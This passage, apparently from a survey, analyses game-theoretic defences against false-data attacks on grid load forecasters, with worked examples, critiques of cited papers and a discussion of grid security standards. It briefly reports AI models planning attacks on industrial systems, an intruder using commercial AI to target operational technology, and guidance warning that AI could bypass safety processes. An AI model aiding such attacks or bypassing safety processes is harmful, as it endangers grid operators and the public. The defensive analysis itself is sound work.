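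## Repeated attacks and attackers of unknown type

Poisoned data can cause errors long after the attacker has left. A forecaster that uses the last 24 hourly readings, like Barreto and Koutsoukos's, uses the same false reading 24 times. New England's search for similar past days could retrieve a false record months later. A single-round game can add an estimate of this later damage to today's payoff, but it cannot represent actions that change the game the players face tomorrow. It also usually assumes that the players know the payoffs from the start and that the defender knows what the attacker wants. For example, the monitoring game of Pilz and colleagues has one round and one attacker, whose gains the utility knows.

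No published repeated game appears to address load forecasts. The closest work is *Detect, Repair and Audit*, whose detector processes electricity data in order and keeps a rolling history of trusted readings. Accepted readings enter the history unchanged, while rejected readings are replaced by a repaired version or a simple fallback forecast, so each decision affects the evidence available for later ones. Six small models each evaluate one kind of evidence, and a seventh combines their outputs. All seven train on a shared reward that penalizes missed attacks, false alarms and slow decisions.

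In one comparison, this system scored 0.965 out of 1 for detection, and a network trained on labelled examples with the same inputs scored 0.951, so training for long-run reward added little. The attacks came from two existing methods that did not learn from the detector's decisions, which makes this a control problem rather than a game. An attacker who did learn from them could try to corrupt the trusted history gradually by getting slightly altered readings accepted each day.

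### A game with clean and corrupted days

In a Markov game, today's actions change the state in which tomorrow's round is played. For a load forecaster, the state could be the condition of its recent data. Let ℓ(s, a, d) be the defender's loss today in state s if the attacker does a and the defender does d, and let P(s′ | s, a, d) be the probability that tomorrow's state is s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much tomorrow's losses count today. If the game is zero-sum, the value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted loss the defender can expect from that state when both players play optimally:

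V(s) = min over p, max over a, of Σ_d p(d) · [ℓ(s, a, d) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, d) · V(s′)]

Here p(d) is the probability that the defender chooses action d. In each state the players face a matrix game whose entries include both the immediate payoff and the value of the next state. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this equation has exactly one solution V and that each player has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

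The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from a real utility. Each day is either clean or corrupted, and γ is 0.9. On a clean day, the defender loses 2 by monitoring and gains 3 from the attacker if the attacker is caught. An unmonitored attack causes no loss that day but corrupts the next day, when the defender loses 10. The day after a corrupted day is clean. Neither player has a choice on a corrupted day.

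Let V be the value of a clean day. The value of a corrupted day is then 10 + 0.9V, and the defender's losses on a clean day are:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | −1 + 0.9V | 2 + 0.9V |
| Don't monitor | 9 + 0.81V | 0.9V |

The entry for an unmonitored attack is 0.9 × (10 + 0.9V). Let x be the probability of monitoring. The attacker is indifferent between attacking and waiting when

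3x = (1 − x)(9 − 0.09V)

If the attacker always waits, the defender loses 2x on average each day, so V = 2x + 0.9V, or V = 20x. Putting this into the first equation gives x ≈ 0.72 and V ≈ 14.4.

The defender is indifferent between monitoring and not monitoring when the cost of monitoring, 2, equals its expected benefit. During an attack, monitoring gains the defender 3 and avoids a future loss of 9 − 0.09V, or about 7.7. If the attacker attacks with probability y, then 2 = y × (3 + 7.7), which gives y ≈ 0.19. In equilibrium, the defender monitors on 72 percent of clean days, the attacker attacks on 19 percent of them, and about one day in 20 is corrupted.

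A defender who counts only today's losses never monitors, because an unmonitored attack causes no loss today. The next table shows what happens if the attacker knows the policy and takes the future into account.

| Defender's policy on clean days | Attacker's response | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never monitor | Attack every clean day | 47.4 |
| Always monitor | Never attack | 20.0 |
| Monitor 72% of the time | Indifferent | 14.4 |

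A computer can solve larger games by adding one day at a time. With one day left, the defender in this example does not monitor. With two days left, an undetected attack leads to a discounted loss of 9, so the defender monitors with probability 75 percent on the first of them. Each added day reduces the largest error in the values by at least a tenth.

The discount factor affects the results less than how long the false data last. At 0.9, a loss ten days away counts for only 35 percent of its size, which is a very steep discount for a utility. Raising the factor to 0.999 increases the monitoring probability only to 74 percent, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces it to 59 percent. If each successful attack corrupted two days instead of one, with a loss of 10 each day, the defender would monitor 83 percent of the time and the attacker would attack 12 percent of the time.

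The example also assumes that the defender knows which days have clean data. A real utility may not know whether its recent data are false, so it would have to act on the probability that they are, which makes the game much harder to solve.

### Learning a policy from simulated play

The value equation requires known losses and transition probabilities. When these are unknown, the players can learn a policy by playing many rounds in a simulator. One method, minimax-Q, keeps a table with an estimated long-run loss, Q(s, a, d), for every combination of state and actions. It repeats four steps:

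1. Each player usually follows its current policy but sometimes tries a random action.
2. The simulator returns today's loss and the next state, s′.
3. The algorithm moves the table entry towards the new evidence: Q(s, a, d) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, d) + α · [ℓ + γV(s′)], where α is the learning rate.
4. It solves the matrix game for state s again, using linear programming, to update V(s) and both players' policies.

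Suppose the entry for an unmonitored attack on a clean day is 5, the estimated value of a corrupted day is 20, and α is 0.3. After one such attack, the entry becomes 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.9 × 20) = 8.9. It approaches its correct value of about 20.7 as the players revisit the combination and the other estimates improve.

In step 4, ordinary Q-learning picks the single action with the highest estimated value instead of solving a matrix game. This works when the environment does not respond to the policy, but an attacker can exploit a defender who always takes the same action in a given state.

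Minimax-Q also requires the opponent's actions as input. A simulator can supply them, but a real defender may never learn of an attack it missed. The method therefore suits planning in advance better than learning during operation.

### False prices on a small network

*Securing demand–response in smart grids against false pricing attacks* (Tang, Guerrero and Zio, 2024) applies minimax-Q to a simulated local network with 34 nodes. The attacker halves the electricity prices that some customers' meters receive. Those customers may then use more power, which can overload lines and force the operator to cut off some demand. The defender chooses which meters to protect. Neither player knows in advance how customers will respond to prices.

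The game is zero-sum, with the cost of unserved demand as the attacker's payoff. The table shows the percentage of demand left unserved.

| Nodes attacked | No defence | One node protected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38% | About 0.17% |
| 16 | 1.96% | About 1.2% |

Protecting one node reduced unserved demand by about 55 percent in the smaller attack and 39 percent in the larger one, which targeted 16 nodes. Tang and colleagues report a reduction of 50 to 70 percent, but their result for the larger attack is below that range. Protecting four nodes in the 16-node attack reduced unserved demand to 0.8 percent. The learned defence concentrated on a few vulnerable nodes, even when the attacker could reach more nodes than the defender could protect.

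Even on this small network, there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose 16 of 33 customers. Tang and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose only groups of neighbouring nodes, which left 18 options. A defence that is optimal against those 18 might do worse against a more scattered attack.

In the model, if false prices raise demand above the day-ahead schedule, the true price rises in the following hour, and customers who receive that price may use less power. But the game's state records only whether any demand went unserved, so the players' policies cannot depend on the current price.

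This game concerns prices sent to customers, not load forecasts. A forecasting version would need a state that describes the data in the forecaster's memory, a model of how long false readings affect its forecasts, and payoffs based on the cost of buying power or of running short.

### Attacks in several stages

Changes to the state matter more in *Reinforcement-learning-based dynamic defense strategy of multistage game against dynamic load altering attack* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The attacker manipulates real demand through remotely controlled equipment to force generators off the network one at a time. Each loss can overload lines and cause further failures. The state records which of the 46 lines in a 39-bus test network still work, and at each stage the defender chooses which controllable demand to protect.

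The attacker aims to make the operator cut off at least half the load. Guo and colleagues used minimax-Q with a discount factor of 0.8 and repeated the whole learning process 50 times.

| Defence | Load cut off |
|---|---|
| Learned policy that responds to the state | 3,398 MW on average |
| Three fixed choices of protected loads | 3,602 MW, 3,828 MW and 3,895 MW |
| Plan based on the worst attack calculated in advance | 3,710 MW |

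The learned policy reduced the loss by 6 to 13 percent compared with the fixed defences, but the attacker still reached its goal in three moves. Guo and colleagues list seven results for the learned policy, ranging from 3,200 to 4,005 megawatts. That range is wider than the gap between the policy's average and the result for any other defence.

The payoffs also make the comparison hard to interpret. The attacker earns 1 for a move that increases the total load cut off, and 10 for a move that brings it to half or more. Three successful moves therefore earn 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.64 × 10 = 8.2, whether the final loss is 3,398 or 3,895 megawatts. Because the payoffs did not directly reward the smaller loss, the saving may be partly accidental. Using the megawatts lost as the payoff would test the method more fairly.

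Shapley's theorem guarantees a unique value for the game but not a unique equilibrium, because several policies can achieve the same value. Guo and colleagues describe the equilibrium as unique, but their 50 runs produced 11 different sequences of defensive actions.

Load-altering attacks change actual demand, while attacks on forecasts change the data about it. A game about forecasts could keep the sequence of moves, but it would also have to account for missing information. Both players can see that a line has failed, but a defender may not know that an earlier attack has corrupted the forecaster's historical data.

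### Training the players in turn

A table of Q-values becomes too large when the state contains many continuous readings. Multi-agent reinforcement learning can replace the table with neural networks that choose each player's actions. A common approach holds one player's policy fixed while the other learns a response, then swaps their roles.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to protect sensors that measure voltages and currents across a grid. The defender repeatedly shuffles the sensors' identifiers, so false data aimed at one sensor may land on another. After initial training, the defender stayed fixed while an attacker learned for 10,000 steps. The defender then adapted to that attacker, and the attacker trained again against the improved defender.

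The attacker could see how many sensors the defender was shuffling, but not the new assignment. Fewer than 2.6 percent of its attacks both hit their intended sensors and escaped detection. The test ended with the attacker's turn, which made it more demanding because the attacker could look for weaknesses in the final defence. The result does not establish an equilibrium, because a better learning algorithm might find an attack that this one missed.

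Taking turns can also cycle without settling, as it does in the two-sensor game when neither player randomizes. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) describes a way to avoid this in a road traffic game. Each player keeps a growing list of policies. The algorithm finds the equilibrium mixture over the current lists, trains a new response for each player, adds the responses to the lists and repeats. In the two-sensor game, once both lists contain A and B, the algorithm finds the correct probability of 1/3 for A.

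Neither paper concerns load forecasts. If these methods were applied to forecasting, the defender's actions could include accepting a reading, repairing it or retraining the model, and the attacker's reward would have to reflect the resulting cost. Each trial would need to last long enough for false data to enter the archive and affect later forecasts.

### When the defender does not know the attacker's type

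A utility may not know whether it faces a generating company seeking profit or a saboteur. A Bayesian Stackelberg game gives each type of attacker, θ, a probability β(θ). The defender commits to an action d, and the attacker, who knows its own type, chooses its best response, a*(d, θ). The defender therefore chooses d to

maximize Σ_θ β(θ) · U_D(d, a*(d, θ), θ)

where U_D is the defender's payoff. For example, suppose monitoring costs a utility 6 a day. A profit-seeker gains 4 from an undetected attack and loses 6 if caught, so it attacks only if the utility monitors less than 40 percent of the time. A saboteur gains 20 and loses 5, so it attacks if the utility monitors less than 80 percent of the time. An undetected attack costs the utility 5 if it comes from the profit-seeker and 20 if it comes from the saboteur. A detected attack costs it nothing beyond the monitoring.

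| Monitoring rate | Who attacks | Expected loss, 10% chance of saboteur | Expected loss, 30% chance of saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Either type | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Just over 40% | Saboteur only | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Just over 80% | Neither type | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The higher monitoring rate becomes worthwhile once the probability of a saboteur exceeds 20 percent. A small change in the utility's estimate of this probability can therefore double the best monitoring rate.

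The utility uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the attacker's type. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent probability that the attacker is a saboteur, then finds an old false record in its archive from a day when reserves were low. If a saboteur was five times as likely as a profit-seeker to attack on such a day, the odds of a saboteur rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36 percent. The utility should then monitor just over 80 percent of the time. At that rate neither type attacks, so the utility learns nothing more about the attacker's type.

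*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with a game against an attacker of unknown type. A virtual power plant is a group of small devices, such as solar panels and batteries, that an operator controls together. The operator does not know whether the attacker will falsify measurements, alter commands or block data, or how aggressive and stealthy the attacker will be.

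The defender makes small secret changes to the output of some devices and checks whether the expected change in voltage appears at others. A missing or distorted response suggests an attack. The defender uses the results to update its beliefs, then uses the game to calculate a recommended size for the next changes. A reinforcement-learning policy can depart from this recommendation but is penalized for doing so.

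Algikar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the possible actions are bounded and the payoffs are continuous, but they do not prove that the learning process reaches it. In their formula for the attacker's payoff, the probability of detection depends only on the attacker's own action, so the defender influences the attacker mainly through detection results from earlier rounds.

In the hardest tests, both the attacker's behaviour and the network's layout changed. The table shows how well the defender identified the type of attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. TD3 and PPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

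| Method | 13-bus network | 123-bus network |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | 0.620 | 0.520 |
| TD3 with the game | 0.714 | 0.717 |
| PPO alone | 0.670 | 0.632 |
| PPO with the game | 0.591 | 0.587 |
| Random changes, no learning | 0.660 | 0.517 |

Adding the game improved TD3 in all six of the paper's mixed-attack tests and made PPO worse in all six. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that adding the game consistently beats reinforcement learning alone. The results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.26 in the tests shown here. On the smaller network, random changes did better than both TD3 alone and PPO with the game.

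This model does not concern load forecasts, and a utility cannot test a forecast of tomorrow's demand by changing a device's output and watching the voltage. A forecasting version would need other evidence to distinguish types of attacker. For example, a profit-seeker might lower forecasts mainly when real-time power is expensive, while a saboteur might wait for days with little spare capacity. An attacker who knew how the defender interpreted such evidence could sometimes mislead the defender by choosing a different day.

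### Several attackers at once

Attackers with different aims may also be active at the same time. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) models a grid operator who first chooses how to defend the grid. The attackers then play a game among themselves, each choosing false data for its own benefit. The payoffs include the costs of attack and defence. The game does not concern load forecasts.

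Sanjab and Saad prove that the attackers' game has an equilibrium. Their numerical results show that the attackers can work against one another, and that the operator can be worse off if it lacks information about what the attackers are doing.

Attacks on a load forecast could cancel each other. Suppose a generator gains $20 for every megawatt-hour by which the forecast falls, and a large buyer of real-time power gains $20 for every megawatt-hour by which it rises. Changing the forecast by δ megawatt-hours costs either attacker $0.10 × δ². Each does best with a change of 100 megawatt-hours, whatever the other does. An attacker acting alone would gain $2,000 and spend $1,000. If both attack, the forecast does not change, and each loses the $1,000 it spent.

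If the utility then blocks only the buyer's attack, the forecast falls by 100 megawatt-hours. With a price gap of $20 per megawatt-hour, the utility's bill rises by $2,000. Two attackers who both want a lower forecast would instead reduce it by 200 megawatt-hours. Their attacks might also be easier to detect, because two changes that would each stay below the detection threshold could together exceed it.

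A full model for load forecasting would need to specify which data each attacker can reach and how their changes combine inside the forecaster. In a neural network, the combined effect of two changes may differ from the sum of their separate effects. The utility would also need to estimate how many attackers are active, which is difficult when their attacks cancel out, because the forecast then looks normal.

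## Where the models fall short for real power grids

All these models need numbers for what an attack costs, what the attacker gains and how often attackers try. Nobody appears to have published an account of a real attack on a load forecaster that could provide those numbers. Bin Kamilin and Yamaguchi noted in 2025 that such attacks had not yet appeared in real life. The grid incidents reported since then had other targets.

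In three reported cases, attackers wanted access to equipment rather than influence over a forecast. Dragos, an industrial security company, reported that a group it calls Electrum targeted combined heat and power plants and renewable energy management systems in Poland, according to SecurityBrief US. Another group, Kamacite, scanned industrial devices in the United States between March and July 2025. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes attacks on controllers in water and energy systems since at least March 2026 by a group that US agencies believe has links to Iran.

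No attack is on record, but a small one could have gone unnoticed because it would look like an ordinary bad forecast. PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the eastern United States, had an average error of 1.17 percent in its hourly peak forecasts in November 2025, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-012-2*. If false data had raised that error to 1.5 percent, staff might have blamed the weather.

Operators can estimate part of the damage from an attack using ordinary forecast errors. They have years of records showing what an error of a given size cost them, and the cost does not depend on who caused the error. But these records don't show an attacker's costs or aims, and an attacker could pick the days when an error does the most harm.

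Even a long record of attacks could mislead. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give a made-up example with two kinds of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

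Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with B as with A. A looks more dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who saw only the totals would guard against A, which could push the elite attackers towards B and make matters worse.

### Payoffs that both players know

A Nash equilibrium normally requires each player to know the other's payoffs. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic when the players are trying to hide information from each other. Allowing for several types of attacker helps only partly, because the standard solution for simultaneous moves still assumes that the players assign the same probabilities to those types and know that they do.

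Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, advises only the defender:

1. The defender estimates its own losses for each combination of defence and attack.
2. It describes its uncertainty about the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs with probability distributions.
3. It draws many possible attackers from these distributions and works out what each would do.
4. It uses the results as attack probabilities and picks the defence with the lowest expected loss.

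In the monitoring game of Pilz and colleagues, for example, suppose the utility thinks a strong attack gains the attacker between 25 and 45, with every value equally likely, and the other numbers stay the same. If the utility plans for the midpoint, 35, it monitors just over 71.1 percent of the time, but half the possible attackers still make a strong attack and its expected loss is 20.2. Monitoring just over 77.6 percent of the time deters every possible attacker from making a strong attack and reduces the expected loss to 9.5.

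The attacker's beliefs are harder to estimate than its gains, because they include beliefs about the defender. The defender has to model how the attacker models the defender, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add, then use a distribution that favours no particular answer and check whether the recommendation is sensitive to that choice.

In one example, a defender has secretly divided its resources equally between two sites. If the attacker knew this, the defender should leave them where they are, and an attack on either site would fail half the time. But the defender believes that the attacker overestimates the resources at site 1. Under the model, the defender should move 15 percent of the total from site 1 to site 2, where the predicted probability of an attack is 94 percent. This raises the predicted chance that the attack fails to about 63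 percent. If the defender has misjudged the attacker, who then strikes site 1, that chance falls to 35 percent.

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, take the opposite approach and assume that the attacker has a perfect model of the system. They argue that a less informed attacker can do no more damage. They also found that public sources often contain everything needed to plan a devastating attack.

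A defender who cautiously assumes that the attacker sees everything gives up the benefits of secrecy. In a study by Brown and colleagues of a section of the US border in Arizona, sensors and patrols that an infiltrator could see raised the chance of detection from 4 percent to at most 11 percent. Hidden sensors and surprise roadblocks raised it to 60 percent. The researchers warn that infiltrators would eventually learn about these hidden measures, and the defender might then need to randomize.

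### Rational attackers with one aim

The models also assume that attackers choose the best action for a single goal. Rios and Rios Insua argue that research on terrorists supports this assumption, since terrorists tend to use limited resources where they can do significant damage with a high chance of success. An attacker's mistakes also don't hurt a defender who minimizes the worst possible loss, because they can't raise the loss above that level.

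The choice of the attacker's goal is a more serious problem, since profit-seekers and saboteurs need different defences. The attackers in both 2019 games want money, whereas Dragos described deliberate attempts to affect operating equipment in Poland. A utility can identify the best defences against each motive and spend first on those that are among the best against both.

### A fixed attack budget

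The best defence can change with the attack budget, as it did in the choice between averaging two models and drawing one at random. Brown and colleagues recommend solving a model for a range of budgets and using common sense to choose among the results.

They did this for oil pipelines that serve the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in Louisiana. Without protection, an attacker could stop all output by destroying the two storage sites. If the defender protected a connected backbone of pipes and pumps, the attacker would have to destroy at least seven other components to cut output below half. A ten-mile security zone around each storage site preserved three-quarters of capacity against any number of attacks.

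A defence like the security zone does not require an accurate estimate of the budget. For a load forecaster, a simple backup model that uses no weather data could serve a similar purpose. It would be less accurate on normal days, but no change to the weather feed, however large, could affect it.

### More than one way in

Most of the models give the attacker one route, such as a weather feed or a set of meters, but real intruders have more options. SANS, a security training organization, reports that attackers increasingly target engineering firms and other suppliers with trusted access to many industrial sites. It also notes that defenders who concentrated on controllers overlooked the systems that operators use to see and manage their processes. An intruder who reached such a system could change the forecast displayed to operators without tampering with the forecaster.

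Chee-Wooi Ten and colleagues at two Michigan universities modelled several routes into power transmission systems. KeAi Publishing's *How insider threats reshape cybersecurity risks in power grids* summarized their study on November 20, 2026. Their framework estimates the long-run probability of each of several system states and combines these probabilities with the possible consequences.

A small example with invented numbers shows how such a calculation works. An outside attacker breaks into a utility's office network on 2 percent of normal days. Each day after that, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of reaching the control systems, and the utility has a 40 percent chance of removing the attacker first. Once the attacker reaches the control systems, the utility has a 50 percent chance each day of restoring normal operation. In the long run, the control systems are compromised about 0.8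 percent of the time.

If the attacker is instead an insider who goes straight to the control systems on 1 percent of normal days, attacks are half as frequent as the outsider's, but the control systems are compromised about 2 percent of the time. Ten and colleagues similarly found that attacks with inside help reached serious states through fewer and more probable steps, so few visible steps do not necessarily mean low risk.

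Among several simulated safeguards, segmentation did best overall when the risks were weighted evenly. Segmentation divides a network into parts and checks every connection between them. It reduced exposure to cyber compromise by 68.55 percent but improved the defender's objective, a combined measure of the risks, by only 7.6 percent, so most of the combined risk must have come from elsewhere. Dedicated workstations for privileged users reduced the exposure from links between computers and physical equipment by 45.58 percent.

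In a study that did not model load forecasts, no single safeguard substantially reduced all the major risks, and the best choice depended on the assumed mix of outsiders, insiders and compromised suppliers. This is still a reason for caution about games that include only one attack route. Long-run probabilities are also less reliable if they assume a fixed chance for each step, because an attacker who finds one route closed will probably try another more often.

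### Rare and very large losses

Average losses can be misleading when a few attacks do most of the damage. Suppose an attack usually costs $2,000, but one in 10,000 causes a blackout that costs $1 billion. The average is about $102,000. A researcher who simulated 1,000 attacks would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no blackout and therefore estimating the average at $2,000.

Optimization partly solves this problem, because it searches for the most damaging attack instead of relying on random sampling to find it. A defender can also minimize the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases, which is about $10 million in this example. But that figure depends on the one-in-10,000 estimate, which nobody can check without a record of attacks.

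The cost of a shortage may also rise faster than its size, but Brown and colleagues assume a cost of $1,000 for each megawatt-hour of unserved demand, however large the shortage. Brown and Cox argue that an attack on a substation should be judged by whether it could cause a blackout like the one in the northeastern United States in 2003, which requires a model of the whole system.

### Small test systems

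Pilz and colleagues simulated 25 households, Barreto and Koutsoukos 109 loads, and Chen and colleagues a network of at most 118 buses. Before this work on load forecasting attacks, *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2004) also used standard test networks for its bilevel models of physical attacks on grids.

Adding a defender makes these problems much harder. Brown and colleagues could find the worst attack on a full-scale grid, but not the best defence against it. They therefore tested the defence problem on a 48-bus network with 69 power lines. Even there, a defender has about 8.4 billion ways to choose eight lines to protect. The attacker could destroy four lines, or more if two shared the same towers.

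| Lines protected | Hourly cost of the worst attack |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four in the original worst attack, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight | $421,028 |

The best defence protected only two of the four lines that the attacker would originally have destroyed. The obvious rule of protecting those four first made the worst attack 28 percent more expensive, which supports using models. However, this result does not show that a real grid would gain as much.

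Brown and colleagues reply that detailed models are feasible. By 2006 they had about 70 case studies in which teams gathered public data on real infrastructure and planned attacks on it. Grid operators already run similar power-flow calculations, sometimes thousands of times a day. But the models by Brown and colleagues concern physical damage, and the laws of power flow describe what happens when a line fails. To learn how a neural network forecaster responds to false data, a utility would have to test a copy of its own forecaster on its own archive, because there is no comparable law to calculate the response from.

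### The dispute over attack probabilities

Analysts of infrastructure security disagree about whether to estimate the probability of an attack at all. The choice, as *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) frames it, is between treating an attack as an uncertainty for the defender and treating it as the attacker's decision. Conventional risk assessment takes the first approach and multiplies three numbers:

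risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequence

Engineers developed this kind of assessment for accidents. Its supporters consider expected damage a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argue that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the probability of a natural disaster.

Brown and Cox disagree, because an attacker can respond to the estimate. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because they are too well defended and the bottom two because they are too hard. The attacker is then certain to choose the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker responded to it.

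The estimate can fail even if it stays secret. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. The attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work, and chooses A if both would. The table shows the expected deaths, calculated from their numbers.

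| Defender's choice | Attacker can test neither plan | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Under conventional analysis, the defender expects attack B, because it is more likely to succeed, and protects against it. This is correct only if the attacker can test neither plan. A defender who does not know what the attacker can test should protect against both, because the worst result is 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox call this robust optimization, which minimizes the largest expected loss over all the attack probabilities the defender considers possible.

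Attackers can study a load forecaster by trying out false temperatures on a trained copy, like the one Chen and colleagues used in their tests. A utility that ranks attacks by how difficult they look from its own control room could therefore misjudge which one to expect.

The table also shows the argument against worst-case planning. If the attacker can test neither plan, protecting against both doubles the expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000. Adversarial risk analysis tries to avoid such extra deaths by using whatever the defender knows about the attacker. But it again needs probabilities for the attacker's actions, and the economist John Harsanyi objected to earlier methods of this kind because such probabilities are so hard to assess.

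In *Game Theory and Risk Analysis*, Cox (2009) considers the two fields complementary. Risk analysis estimates the consequences of each pair of actions, and game theory separates what the players choose from what happens by chance. Cox also notes that when the defender moves first and the attacker observes the result, analysts can often solve the problem without most game-theory concepts. Much of the work on load forecasts, including adversarial training and the choice of detection thresholds, fits this description.

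### What operators do instead

Grid operators rely mainly on rules, staff and spare capacity. In North America, the reliability organization NERC sets mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid. These Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are stricter for systems whose failure would have a larger impact.

In a January 2026 roadmap, NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside the medium- and high-impact categories. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The roadmap recommends changes for the near and intermediate term, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026). RTO Insider reported that FERC has also approved a new standard for protecting communications between control centres. The standard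 would not stop an attacker who falsifies weather data before the operator receives it.

A mandatory standard has an advantage over a game model because it does not depend on a guess about the attacker's payoffs. But the standard is public, so an attacker can read it and look for what it leaves out, much as the attacker does in a Stackelberg game. KeAi Publishing suggests that Ten and colleagues' framework could complement CIP by adding probabilities to a compliance-based evaluation.

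The main official guidance on AI in operational technology is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. It warns that models can drift as conditions change and that AI could bypass safety processes. It advises operators to assess whether they need AI, keep humans involved in decisions and monitor the system's performance continuously.

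Drift makes normal forecast errors larger, which leaves more room for hidden attacks. Demand is changing quickly. NERC's 2025 assessment forecasts that the summer peak will grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, mostly because of data centres and the digital economy. According to ReliabilityFirst, this growth is more than 69 percent higher than the growth forecast the year before.

None of the published games about load forecasts includes a human reviewer like New England's. Operators can also correct problems that no forecast anticipated. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes a sudden loss of demand that raised frequency and voltage until operators restored normal conditions. A human reviewer may still accept a plausible forecast error of a few percent.

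Reserves protect against errors from any cause, so an operator can plan them without knowing who the attacker is. A model can help set their size. Suppose the reserve is 300 megawatts and an attacker could lower the forecast by 400 megawatts without triggering the utility's checks. If the forecast is already 180 megawatts too low, the total error is 580 megawatts and the operator is 280 megawatts short. The operator can then compare the cost of more reserves with the cost of stricter checks.

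Saman Zonouz also argued for planning for failure in Georgia Tech's article. The stated goal there is a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it. Brown and Cox recommend that governments spend less effort guessing where attacks will happen and more calculating which investments would make infrastructure most resilient.

### When attacks become cheaper

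An equilibrium calculated with last year's attack costs may no longer be valid. In October 2026, the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems from information about the targets. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three of the models produced a working plan in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts, and the best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36.2 percent.

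The models only planned attacks, and Frenos did not name the models. It used a fairly simple set-up, so better tools might raise the success rates. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that, in a separate test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI models operated equipment in an isolated laboratory and met every objective in eight scenarios.

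An attacker who broke into several Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026 used commercial AI models to identify and target operational technology, according to ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026). These intrusions did not involve a load forecast, but they suggest that specialist knowledge, which Help Net Security describes as the main remaining obstacle to wrecking industrial plants, is becoming easier to obtain.

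Suppose an attacker in the monitoring game must first spend 10 on expertise, in addition to the costs in Pilz and colleagues' example. A weak attack is then unprofitable, and the utility can deter strong attacks by monitoring just over 44 percent of the time. The table shows how these results change as costs fall.

| Attacker's costs | Monitoring needed to deter strong attacks | Utility's loss at that rate | Loss if it still monitors 44% of the time |
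|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs plus 10 for expertise | 44.0% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Original costs | 71.7% | 8.9 | 33.2 |
| A tenth of the original costs | 92.9% | 11.0 | 33.2 |

Keeping the old monitoring rate costs the utility far more than updating it. The utility might also not notice that the rate has become too low until the first strong attack, because it would have seen no attacks before then.

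Cheaper attacks can also become larger. In the earlier example of an attacker who earns $20 for each megawatt-hour, halving the cost of altering temperatures would double the attacker's best change from 2 degrees to 4, and the forecast would fall by 240 megawatts instead of 120. The two-sensor game does not include attack costs, so the defender should still use sensor A a third of the time. A detection threshold also still limits the size of a hidden attack, unless cheaper tools give the attacker access to more of the data.

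If attacks become more frequent, defences that reduce everyday accuracy, such as splitting the forecasting task among several models, become easier to justify.

Defenders can use AI too. Experts interviewed by Alspach (2026) in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* expect it to help protect systems that have been hard to secure. US officials already use it to find weaknesses in the grid, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). If AI halved the cost of monitoring to 5 and cut the cost of attacks to a tenth, the utility could monitor 92.9 percent of the time and lose 6.3, less than the 8.9 it lost at the original costs.
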